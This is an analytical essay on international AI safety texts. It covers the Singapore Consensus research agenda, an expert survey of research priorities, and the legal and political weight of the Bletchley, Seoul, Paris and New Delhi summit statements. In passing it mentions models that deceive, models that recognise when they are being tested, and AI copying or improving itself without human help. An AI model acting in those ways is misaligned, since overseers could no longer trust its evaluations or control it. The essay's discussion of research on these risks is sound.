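| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an "AI incident" | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build more powerful AI, or tamper with it | More challenging |
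| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities could improve a rival's system | More challenging |

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they apply to whole areas, so they may not fit every project within them. For example, sharing tests for biased answers would reveal little of military value, even though evaluations are in the more challenging half of the table.

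Tegmark and colleagues list certain risk evaluations among their areas of mutual interest, and they make a similar distinction. A country that finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide has good reason to warn others, but less reason to share its methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities.

The 2025 edition defined an area of mutual interest as research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 introduction defines it more modestly, as research on which they can collaborate with minimal risk to themselves. A company could accept the newer definition and still decide that sharing was not worth the effort.

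### Where government comes in

Singapore's government convened the meetings and provided much of the staff. Two of the five writing coordinators in 2025 and two of the seven in 2026 worked for IMDA. In 2026 IMDA also supplied four of the seven secretariat members and Lee Wan Sie, who sat on the steering committee.

The government had its own reasons for hosting. Teo (2026) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it hoped to attract businesses and researchers as a place where people could trust the technology. She called safety part of the country's "value proposition" and said the organisers were encouraged by offers to fund the research projects that the scientists prioritised.

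It is less clear whether the government influenced the choice of priorities. Before the second meeting, Teo predicted in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that participants would discuss systems of several interacting AI agents. They did, and the companion report on agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. But researchers were already worried about such systems, so Teo may have been reflecting their concerns.

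In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, IMDA officials wrote that the 2025 text "reflects shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". The text's writers had listed those experts only as contributors, which is a weaker claim.

Other governments took part through their staff. The 2025 contributors included staff from the French, British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. The 2026 contributors included an official from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. No employee of a US federal agency appears on either list, although many American academics and companies do.

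### What speaking in an individual capacity changes

Contributors speak only in an individual capacity, which makes it much easier for them to take part. The EU needed the approval of 27 governments to endorse the Paris statement, but an employee of its AI Office could comment on the Singapore draft without that approval because the comments would not count as the EU's position. Likewise, a Chinese think tank employee and a British official could help with the same text without negotiations between their governments.

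Scientists who contribute to an agenda in a personal capacity do not commit their employers to it. If an Anthropic employee contributes to an agenda that calls for better outside testing, Anthropic has not promised to allow such testing. Employees may still avoid suggestions their employer would dislike, and readers cannot tell when this has happened.

The 2026 edition keeps the condition in the same words, under the list of steering committee members, but the writers are not always careful about what follows from it. In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann welcome expert agreement "across global companies, countries, and institutions". The experts came from companies and countries that, under the condition, had not agreed to anything. The stated goal has also shifted towards emphasising agreement, from encouraging conversations between scientists and policymakers in 2025 to highlighting,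 in 2026, points on which the two groups widely agreed.

An earlier workshop in Singapore protected its participants more than the Singapore Consensus, which shows readers who was involved. Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists in December 2024 to discuss testing AI systems. Their summary attributed no views to named people, and the organisers warned that the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

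### A survey that ranks the priorities

A survey can rank research areas, which the Singapore Consensus does not do. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. For importance, they judged whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

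Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers followed with 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour with 20.19. Six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The mathematical theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom.

Separate scores for importance and tractability also let a funder see why an area ranks low. Respondents rated controls on access to AI systems 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other security problems had a similar gap, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these probably needed more money and time. The spread of answers shows that experts disagreed mostly over how to build safety mechanisms and less over how to evaluate risks.

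The broad preference for evaluations is more believable than any single position in the ranking, because very few people rated each area. Only three respondents scored the top-ranked area for importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings, and they advise readers to treat the results as directional.

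### A short statement that scientists sign

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produce much shorter texts. Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

The Venice meeting in 2024 lasted three days, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. Computer scientists and governance experts discussed how to enforce the "red lines" from the Beijing meeting and agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its three main proposals were that states should prepare for emergencies, set up a "safety assurance framework" and support independent research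 on verification. Under the framework, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines, such as copying or improving themselves without human help.

Most of the Venice statement is about policy, which the Singapore Consensus leaves out. Each signer of the Venice statement also takes responsibility for the whole text, so a signature is stronger evidence of agreement than a contributor's name. But the statement says much less about what to research. Verification is one of its three proposals, whereas the Singapore Consensus divides the subject into separate technical problems.

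### Do the organisers choose who agrees?

One objection is that the organisers choose the participants, so they can largely determine what the participants agree on. People who think the subject is misconceived are less likely to be invited or to accept.

On its web page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI says the document aims to demonstrate "substantial consensus", which is not a neutral way to find out whether a consensus exists. The same people also appear repeatedly. For example, all four founders of IDAIS sat on the 2026 steering committee. Neither edition's account of the process reports how many people declined an invitation.

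Organisers may also settle the subject in advance. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, deals mainly with events that focus on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and include people from American and Chinese institutions. This design is sensible for such an event, but participants will probably not conclude that discrimination in hiring matters more than catastrophic risks.

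A different group can reach different priorities. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* reports that many participants at a meeting, particularly those from the Global South, said safety was first about harms already happening, such as biased outputs, discriminatory systems and misinformation. The Singapore texts also address such harms. Tegmark and colleagues call for studies of inequality and misinformation, and the 2026 edition has policy areas on child abuse images and mental health, but none of its seven policy areas is mainly about discrimination or misinformation.

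The 2026 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They had plenty to disagree about, since their companies compete for customers and the American and Chinese governments compete for influence. Their agreement is informative even if they are not a representative sample, because a claim that rivals accept is more credible than one that only one side makes. Besides, a list of research problems has to come from people who understand them.

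Evaluations also came out on top in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who recruited people in a different way. But the survey does not independently confirm the result, because the two efforts drew on the same research community. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of areas partly from two papers that the Singapore planning committee also used, and they invited many of the people whose work they cited as examples.

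The reply therefore supports only the limited claim that researchers from rival companies and countries consider these problems worth studying. It does not support Casper and Mindermann's claim that the 2026 edition presents "a global understanding" of the top priorities, because the participants came from only 13 countries. Teo herself asked the AI community to involve more small countries. The writers could also make the extent of the agreement easier to judge by publishing how many people they invited, how many came and how many supported each priority. O'Brien and colleagues published comparable figures for their survey, so its weaknesses are easy to see.

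## What does a government commit to under each kind of text?

Neither kind of text legally binds a government. A government that endorses a summit statement makes a political promise, usually one so vague that it is hard to break. A research agenda contains no promises by governments, although officials can put parts of it into effect.

### What makes a text a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A treaty can consist of one document or several, "whatever its particular designation". Calling a text a communiqué or a declaration therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty.

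Summit statements meet part of the definition of a treaty, since they are written texts that states have agreed on. It is harder to tell whether they are also "governed by international law", because two governments can write down the same plan as either a legal duty or a political understanding.

The difference matters if a government fails to do what it promised. Under Article 26 of Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its own law to excuse a failure. The governments at Bletchley left themselves that excuse by recognising that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

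The 1969 convention covers only treaties between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention 1986* (1986) defines treaties that include international organisations in almost the same way, so the test for whether a summit statement is a treaty does not change when the EU joins it.

### An unsigned communiqué and some signed minutes

On 31 May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué that nobody had signed or initialled. In it they announced their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve a dispute over the Aegean continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts. Greece brought the case in August 1976 and offered the communiqué as one basis for the Court's jurisdiction.

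Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it. Greece relied on the French text, in which the prime ministers "ont décidé" (have decided) that the problems "doivent être résolus" (must be resolved). It argued that these words expressed a decision and an obligation.

The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's argument about form because it knew of no rule preventing a joint communiqué from being an international agreement. It looked instead at the wording and the circumstances. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered to go to court jointly with Greece once they had agreed on the questions. The prime ministers had also brought forward a meeting of experts on the shelf, which would have been odd if either country could already sue. Even Greece had later described a special agreement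 as necessary. The Court concluded that the prime ministers had not unconditionally agreed that one side could bring the case alone. It found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction, and it left the two governments to consider what other effects the communiqué might have.

The International Court of Justice reached the opposite result in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The two countries disagreed about several islands and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed minutes of their talks in Doha. Under the minutes, Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991.

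Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to sign one with immediate effect. The Court found that the ministers had done more than summarise a discussion, because they had listed commitments that their governments accepted. It saw no need to consider what the minister had privately intended, since he could not sign such a text and later say he had meant only to record a political understanding. By 15 votes to 1, the Court held that the minutes were an international agreement.

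A court can rule that a text is binding before it settles everything the text requires. In this case, the judges had not settled everything Bahrain owed. They did not yet decide whether Qatar could proceed alone, and gave both countries about five months to submit the whole dispute.

In both cases, the Court inferred the governments' intentions from what they wrote and how they came to write it, and gave little weight to the title or to a minister's later account.

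### The test applied to Bletchley and Seoul

The US State Department applies a more detailed version of the test, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend to create legal obligations, and the language must normally be precise enough to tell whether a party has performed them. The department's example of language that is too vague is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". General language can still create obligations, however, as some articles of the United Nations Charter do. The form matters less, but a lack of signatures, final clauses or a date of entry into force can be evidence that the parties did not intend to be legally bound.

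The Bletchley Declaration looks like a political text on all of these points. In the UK government copy, the firmest promises are to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks, to support a research network and to keep up a global dialogue. No one could say when a government had broken one of them. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The only future date is 2024, when the governments hope to meet again. The text ends with a list of the countries represented, and it has no signatures and no clauses on ratification, withdrawal or disputes.

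The next day, in its chair's summary, the UK government called the declaration "a landmark agreement". It was an agreement in the ordinary sense of the word, but a host's praise cannot make a political text legally binding. Similarly, Bahrain's minister could not turn a legal text into a political one by explaining himself afterwards.

The title of the Seoul Statement of Intent suggests that the statement isn't binding, though the title alone would not settle the matter. The wording also suggests this, since the leaders affirm an intention, express a "shared intent" and articulate a "shared ambition". The Council of the European Union labelled the later Paris statement an "NBI" (non-binding instrument), which suggests that governments understood such texts in the same way.

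Future hosts cannot rely on a modest title to keep a statement from being legally binding. If ten ministers signed "informal notes" under which each country would admit the others' inspectors to its largest data centres from 1 January, they might well have made a treaty under *Qatar v. Bahrain*.

### How strong are the verbs?

In a non-binding text, governments show how firmly they mean a promise mainly by their choice of verb. The table ranks six common verbs from weakest to strongest, based on their plain meaning and ordinary diplomatic usage rather than an official scale. The Seoul examples come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which contains all three Seoul texts. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reprints the full New Delhi Declaration.

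| Verb | What a government does by using it | Text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take note | Registers that something exists, without approving it | New Delhi Declaration | "We take note of the Global AI Impact Commons" |
| Recognise | Accepts that something is true or important | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "We recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" |
| Welcome | Approves of something | Seoul Declaration | "we welcome the Seoul Statement of Intent" |
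| Intend | States a plan for its own conduct | Seoul Statement of Intent | "We intend to coordinate our efforts" |
| Resolve | Announces a firm decision to act | Bletchley Declaration | "we resolve to support an internationally inclusive network" |
| Commit | Gives its word that it will act | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "we are committed to promoting AI education" |

The biggest increase in commitment is from "welcome" to "intend", because a government that intends, resolves or commits says what it will do itself, while one that takes note of, recognises or welcomes something is only commenting on it. In the example from the ministers' statement, the governments recognise that they have a role in establishing frameworks for managing risks, but they do not promise to establish any.

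None of the AI summit statements contains "shall", the word treaties normally use for obligations. Qatar and Bahrain used it in a 1987 exchange of letters, which both accepted as binding, when they agreed that all the disputed matters "shall be referred" to the International Court of Justice.

A strong verb commits a government to very little if its object is weak. The ministers in Seoul used "committed" four times, but never in their section on safety. They were committed to an environment that helps small companies and researchers get access to AI resources, to making more such resources available to researchers, to AI education, and to advances in AI technologies.

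They were more cautious about risk thresholds, saying only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, campaigners and academics to identify levels of severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is much weaker than a duty, but it sets a defined task and a deadline, so it is easier to check than any of the four commitments.

The UK's publicity was firmer than the text. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announces that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". In the earlier Bletchley Declaration, the governments resolved to do four things and never used the word "commit". The UK strengthened that wording in its chair's summary and again in a later note beneath the published declaration, which records that New Zealand "joined the commitment".

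### The Seoul Statement of Intent, paragraph by paragraph

The Seoul Statement of Intent is the summit statement most likely to contain a real promise about safety research, because it deals with almost nothing else. It is less than two pages long. In the opening paragraphs of the UK government copy, the leaders mostly express approval. They affirm that cooperation is important, commend the work of creating AI safety institutes and acknowledge that policy needs reliable evidence.

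The first promise is in paragraph 2.2, where the leaders say they intend to draw on shared scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". Under that qualifier, a government could read the report and leave its policies unchanged on the grounds that no change was appropriate.

In paragraph 2.3 the governments express "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding", including by "endeavouring" to make their technical methods compatible. They promise only that they intend to take these steps, which is a weaker commitment than promising to foster a common understanding or to reach one.

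The most useful content is in paragraph 2.4, which lists seven possible steps. Governments might share information about the capabilities and risks of particular models, monitor harms and incidents, create evaluations and data sets together, or set up shared technical resources. An official at a safety institute could turn any of these into a project. But the list begins with "These steps may include", so a government could take none of them and still be consistent with the text.

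In paragraph 2.5, the governments say they intend to coordinate their efforts in order to define priorities and report progress, among other aims. Regular reports would have given outsiders a way to check on them, but the governments did not settle who would report, to whom or how often. In paragraph 3, they share an ambition to develop an international network "among key partners", whom they do not name.

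The leaders of ten countries and the European Union make every promise jointly, as "we". The text assigns no task to any individual government, ministry or institute. It sets no deadlines, and the only dates in it are those of the Seoul meeting and the previous summit. It commits no money and doesn't mention staff or computing power.

An invented alternative shows what is missing:

> By 31 March 2025, each of our AI safety institutes will publish one evaluation that the others can run, and each government will contribute £2 million to a shared computing cluster.

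This sentence would be no more legally binding unless the governments intended it to be, but on 1 April anyone could have checked which of them had done what they promised.

Some of the vagueness was probably unavoidable. Governments were still creating some of the institutes in May 2024, and a leader usually cannot promise money that a legislature has not approved. These are good reasons for leaving out a budget, but weaker ones for leaving out a deadline for officials to at least meet and choose their priorities.

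### Voluntary initiatives in a voluntary text

The New Delhi Declaration is weaker still. The published text uses "voluntary" ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times.

The repetition has no legal effect, because the declaration is already non-binding. Politically, it leaves a government that endorses the declaration free to choose whether to join the initiatives in it. For example, the governments take note of the first new initiative, a charter on spreading access to AI, as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". A country that endorses the declaration has therefore not joined the charter, and a country that did join would still have no duty to carry it out.

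Unlike the other nine uses of "voluntary", one describes how companies should behave. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which lends some support to those who prefer self-regulation to law. The same sentence also mentions "appropriate policy frameworks", so a government that favours regulation can quote it too.

"Committed" occurs only once, in the declaration's last sentence, where the governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realising the benefits of AI". It is the strongest verb on the scale, but here it commits governments only to advancing shared aspirations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments, which is a fair reading.

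### How a non-binding text can still constrain a government

**Reporting duties.** A government may have to tell its legislature about promises that have no legal force. The United States has had such a rule since 2022, when Congress extended the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, a law on reporting international agreements. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains how it works. Each month, the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying" non-binding instrument, with a detailed description of the legal authority for it. An instrument qualifies in either of two ways:

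- One could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy.
- The chair or senior minority member of either committee has written to the Secretary about it.

The foreign policy test will not cover most AI summit statements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department does not usually send Congress texts from the regular work of international forums if they become public within 30 days. The same applies to the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials. Members of Congress can read the Bletchley Declaration online.

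The leaders of a congressional committee can request an arrangement by letter. In April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to ask for the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary of State included the diplomatic notes in the next month's report. If a president made an unpublished side arrangement at an AI summit, a senator in that position could ask for it in the same way. However, the reporting law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding about military AI might never reach the committees this way.

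The US government must disclose the promise, but the promise remains non-binding. The required descriptions of legal authority have been thin: for every non-binding instrument it had reported publicly up to October 2025, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. The EU's clearance procedure gives more control because member states vote before the endorsement.

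Governments that meet every year can ask each other what they have done, which gives leaders who care about their reputation a reason to have something to report. The UK government's programme for the Seoul meeting, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes updates from a limited number of participants on how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley.

This pressure works only if failure is visible. A government can always say it has "intensified" its cooperation after holding one extra meeting, but it can't as easily claim to have produced proposals on risk thresholds if none exist. The Seoul ministers' cautious sentence on thresholds therefore left them more exposed to criticism than the grander resolutions at Bletchley did.

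Negotiators like to reuse agreed language, so a phrase that requires nothing of governments this year can be the starting point for next year's draft. A promise can gain support this way, as when leaders in Seoul took up the plans from the UK government's chair's statement on safety testing. Similarly, in the AI Action Summit statement, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the global dialogue and scientific panel already agreed at the United Nations. A government that had accepted the same promise twice would find it awkward to deny.

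Precedent can also keep governments from making firm commitments. At the next summit, any country that dislikes a firm promise can propose the New Delhi wording, "voluntary and non-binding", and point out that more than 80 countries have already accepted it.

A summit statement also shows a government's own staff what their leaders have agreed to. According to the Australian government's text, ministers in Seoul planned to share best practices and evaluation data sets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". Other countries cannot enforce that plan, but a minister can order an institute to carry it out. The institute's director can cite the statement when asking for money or when another department objects to sharing data.

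The follow-up may be legally binding even when the summit statement is not. Under US rules, an agreement between agencies counts as an international agreement if it passes the same tests as one between governments. The Code of Federal Regulations lists continuing scientific cooperation, including pooling data, as an example of an arrangement significant enough to qualify. Two safety institutes could create obligations their leaders avoided in Seoul by taking one item from the optional list in paragraph 2.4 and writing down precisely what each would supply.

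### What would give a scientists' agenda official force?

The Singapore Consensus does not by itself commit any government. The parties to a treaty must be states or international organisations, but people contributed to this agenda only as individuals. Contributing as an individual is nearly the opposite of holding "full powers", the Vienna Convention's term for a document in which a state names someone to represent it in making a treaty.

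The agenda is not a political promise either. No government, not even the host, Singapore, declares in it that it intends or resolves to do anything, so a minister could ignore all of it without breaking their word.

Officials can change this in four ways. The example for each is a research problem from the 2026 edition: how to remove the cues that let an AI model recognise that it is being tested.

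A funding call would be the most direct way for a government to commit to part of a research agenda. Suppose a research council offered £10 million over two years for work on one of the agenda's problems and cited the agenda in its announcement. Once the government had signed grants, it would owe that money to the researchers who won them. It would still owe nothing to other countries, since US rules, for example, do not ordinarily treat individual research grants as international agreements. It would also be free to leave the agenda's other problems unfunded.

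The head of a safety institute could instead put the problem in the agency's work plan and assign a team to it for a year. This would need no new law and perhaps no new money. The staff would have to do the work because their employer told them to. A new director or minister could just as easily drop it from the next year's plan.

Governments could also refer to the research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, in a text they negotiate, as they have already done with an evidence report. In Seoul, ministers noted the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report and resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk", while leaders named the report as a guide for their policies. The verb would again matter a great deal, because taking note of the agenda would only acknowledge that it exists, whereas resolving to fund research on its priorities would be a political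 promise. So far governments have done neither in a summit statement. The New Delhi Declaration, the only one negotiated since the agenda's first edition came out, does not mention it.

A law would have the most force of the four acts, and only a law could impose duties on private companies. A parliament could require developers to test their most capable models before release, and require a regulator to approve the methods. It could not simply enact the agenda, because companies cannot comply with a duty that depends on unsolved research, such as using tests that models never recognise as tests. Legislators would have to pay for the research first, or tell the regulator to raise its requirements as the methods improved.

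## Why do governments sign or refuse?

Endorsing a summit statement rarely has drawbacks for a government, whereas refusing annoys the host and makes headlines. Most governments that attend AI summits therefore endorse the statement. The exceptions matter because they include some of the countries with the most advanced AI.

| Text | Countries | Countries outside the EU | Organisations | United States | China | United Kingdom |
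|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 22 | EU | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | 10 | 7 | EU | Endorsed | Absent | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 22 | EU | Endorsed | Absent | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 31 | EU, African Union Commission | Declined | Endorsed | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 | 62 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

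The New Delhi figures include three countries that joined in the days after the summit. Counting New Zealand, which also joined late, would raise the Bletchley total to 29.

The number of countries outside the EU better shows how support grew. The Bletchley text listed only six EU member states by name, and the EU's entry covered the other 21. The Paris text listed all 27 individually, which accounts for 21 of the net gain of 30 countries between the two texts.

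Only eight countries endorsed everything in the table: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. But a missing name doesn't always mean a refusal. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, like the United States and Britain, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are absent from the Paris list. The first four may have objected to the text, stayed away or failed to get it approved in time.

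### Why the published totals differ

On 11 February 2025, the French president's office issued a second list of supporters for the Paris AI Action Summit statement, in addition to the 73 entries in its English release. The French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), matches the Canadian copy of the statement.

The two lists differ only in that Cambodia is missing from the English release. Cambodia may have joined late. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée expected more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

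HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a third total, 64. Counting the English list as far as the Council of Europe, and counting Estonia twice, gives that number.

The different totals reported for New Delhi are consistent. India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations at the close, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), for the total of 88 in most headlines. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February.

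The embassy copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two newcomers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the figure as "89 countries and the EU", which is the total of 91 minus the agricultural fund.

### Bletchley: China says yes

The British government spent weeks persuading China to endorse the Bletchley Declaration. Some members of the governing party disliked the idea, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked the government to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replied in a speech a few days before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to include trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

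The wording of the Bletchley Declaration seems to have made it acceptable to Beijing. In the copy published by the UK government, the governments refer five times to working through "existing" forums. That suits China, which prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and many allies among developing countries. The governments also welcome "development-orientated approaches" that would help poorer countries build their AI capacity. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, made a similar point at the opening session, saying that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI.

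Other features made the text easy to accept. It mentions human rights but not democracy. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, so China did not have to change its domestic rules.

China also had something to gain from attending. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier, and Xi Jinping had just launched a Chinese initiative on global AI governance. Joining the summit series as a founding member made it harder for others to write the rules without China. This is an inference from the timing, and Chinese officials may have had other motives.

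The British compromise was to include China in the declaration but not in the next day's session on safety testing.

### Seoul: China is absent

China's absence from the leaders' texts in Seoul is weak evidence of what China wanted. The UK government copy of the Statement of Intent names the same group that had attended the Bletchley session on safety testing, so the leaders' meeting was in effect that group's second meeting.

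The AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement is more revealing because nearly as broad a group endorsed it as at Bletchley. A South Korean official said beforehand that China would miss the leaders' video meeting but attend the ministers' session the next day. If China did attend, it could have endorsed the statement but did not.

China is not known to have given a reason for its absence from the ministers' list. Brazil and Ireland, which were also Bletchley countries, are missing too, but few people treat their absence as significant. The EU's representative also covered Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new to the list.

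One possible explanation is that cooperation was becoming more selective. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. In Seoul, leaders wanted a network "among key partners", with cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The obvious members were countries with AI safety institutes, and China did not yet have one. A government that expected to be left out of the network had less reason to endorse related statements.

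The ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds could also have deterred China, because it might have led to awkward questions about Chinese models. But China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, so it was evidently willing to discuss severe risks with at least some other governments.

### Paris: Britain explains and the United States does not

Britain said it refused to sign the Paris statement because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, according to HCAMag, which quotes The Guardian. The prime minister's spokesperson also gave a reason broad enough to justify any decision, saying that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", as Pineau and colleagues reported.

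The first two reasons describe the text accurately. The governments merely took note of discussions about AI governance elsewhere. On security, a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, and even for those uses the statement does not repeat the concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology expressed at Bletchley.

But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less about global governance and says little about security except that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important. Britain's stated reasons may have been sincere, but they cannot fully explain its earlier refusal.

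The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain did not want to disagree with the United States. The two countries took the same position on every text in the table. Asked about this in February 2025, the prime minister's spokesperson said the government was not aware of the American reasons. The matching positions are some evidence for this explanation, but close allies with large AI industries would often agree without consulting each other.

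The United States gave no immediate explanation. Press reports described American objections to the wording, and the best public evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation (DW, 2025). He also said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that countries should be wary of technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

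Most of these complaints do not fit the statement well. The statement has only one short paragraph on trust and safety, and it never uses the word "regulation". China's signature is also unlikely to explain the US refusal, because a year later the United States endorsed a text alongside China, Russia and Iran.

The complaint about ideology fits better. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are in the title of the Paris statement, and the governments mention gender equality, the UN's development goals and the need to narrow inequalities. Donald Trump, who had returned to office three weeks earlier, had already ordered federal agencies to end diversity programmes and begun withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The participants also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, which the United States later opposed. An American official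 who endorsed the statement would have been contradicting the president.

Timing probably made matters worse. The statement was nearly finished within ten days of Trump's inauguration, so the new administration could do little except sign it or refuse.

### New Delhi: the United States endorses a text without governance in it

On 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from enjoying the benefits of AI. The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which India released on 21 February.

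There was no contradiction, because the word "governance" does not occur in the text. The text also omits "regulation", "inclusive", "sustainable", "gender", "human rights" and any mention of the United Nations. The section on energy is about "efficient" and "resilient" AI systems. The governments promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that both Washington and Beijing could welcome.

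No public draft shows whether India left these words out to satisfy the Americans. India had its own good reasons to focus on access and economic growth. But it had also co-chaired the Paris summit and seen what happened to a statement that the new US administration disliked. India was still collecting signatures for its own statement after the leaders had gone home, so it very likely took that experience into account.

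The contrast with Paris also shows that governments can object to the subjects a statement covers as well as to the duties it imposes. The Paris statement required almost nothing of the United States, so weakening its commitments would have made little difference while the text still included the UN panel and gender equality. Removing those subjects made endorsement easy.

### A Coruña: a narrower text on military AI

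Two weeks before New Delhi, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain, a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. About 85 countries attended, and 35 endorsed the final document, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined to endorse it.

The document was non-binding, like the AI summit statements, but more specific about conduct. The governments affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI. They supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also encouraged each other to share information about how they oversee military AI, as far as national security allowed.

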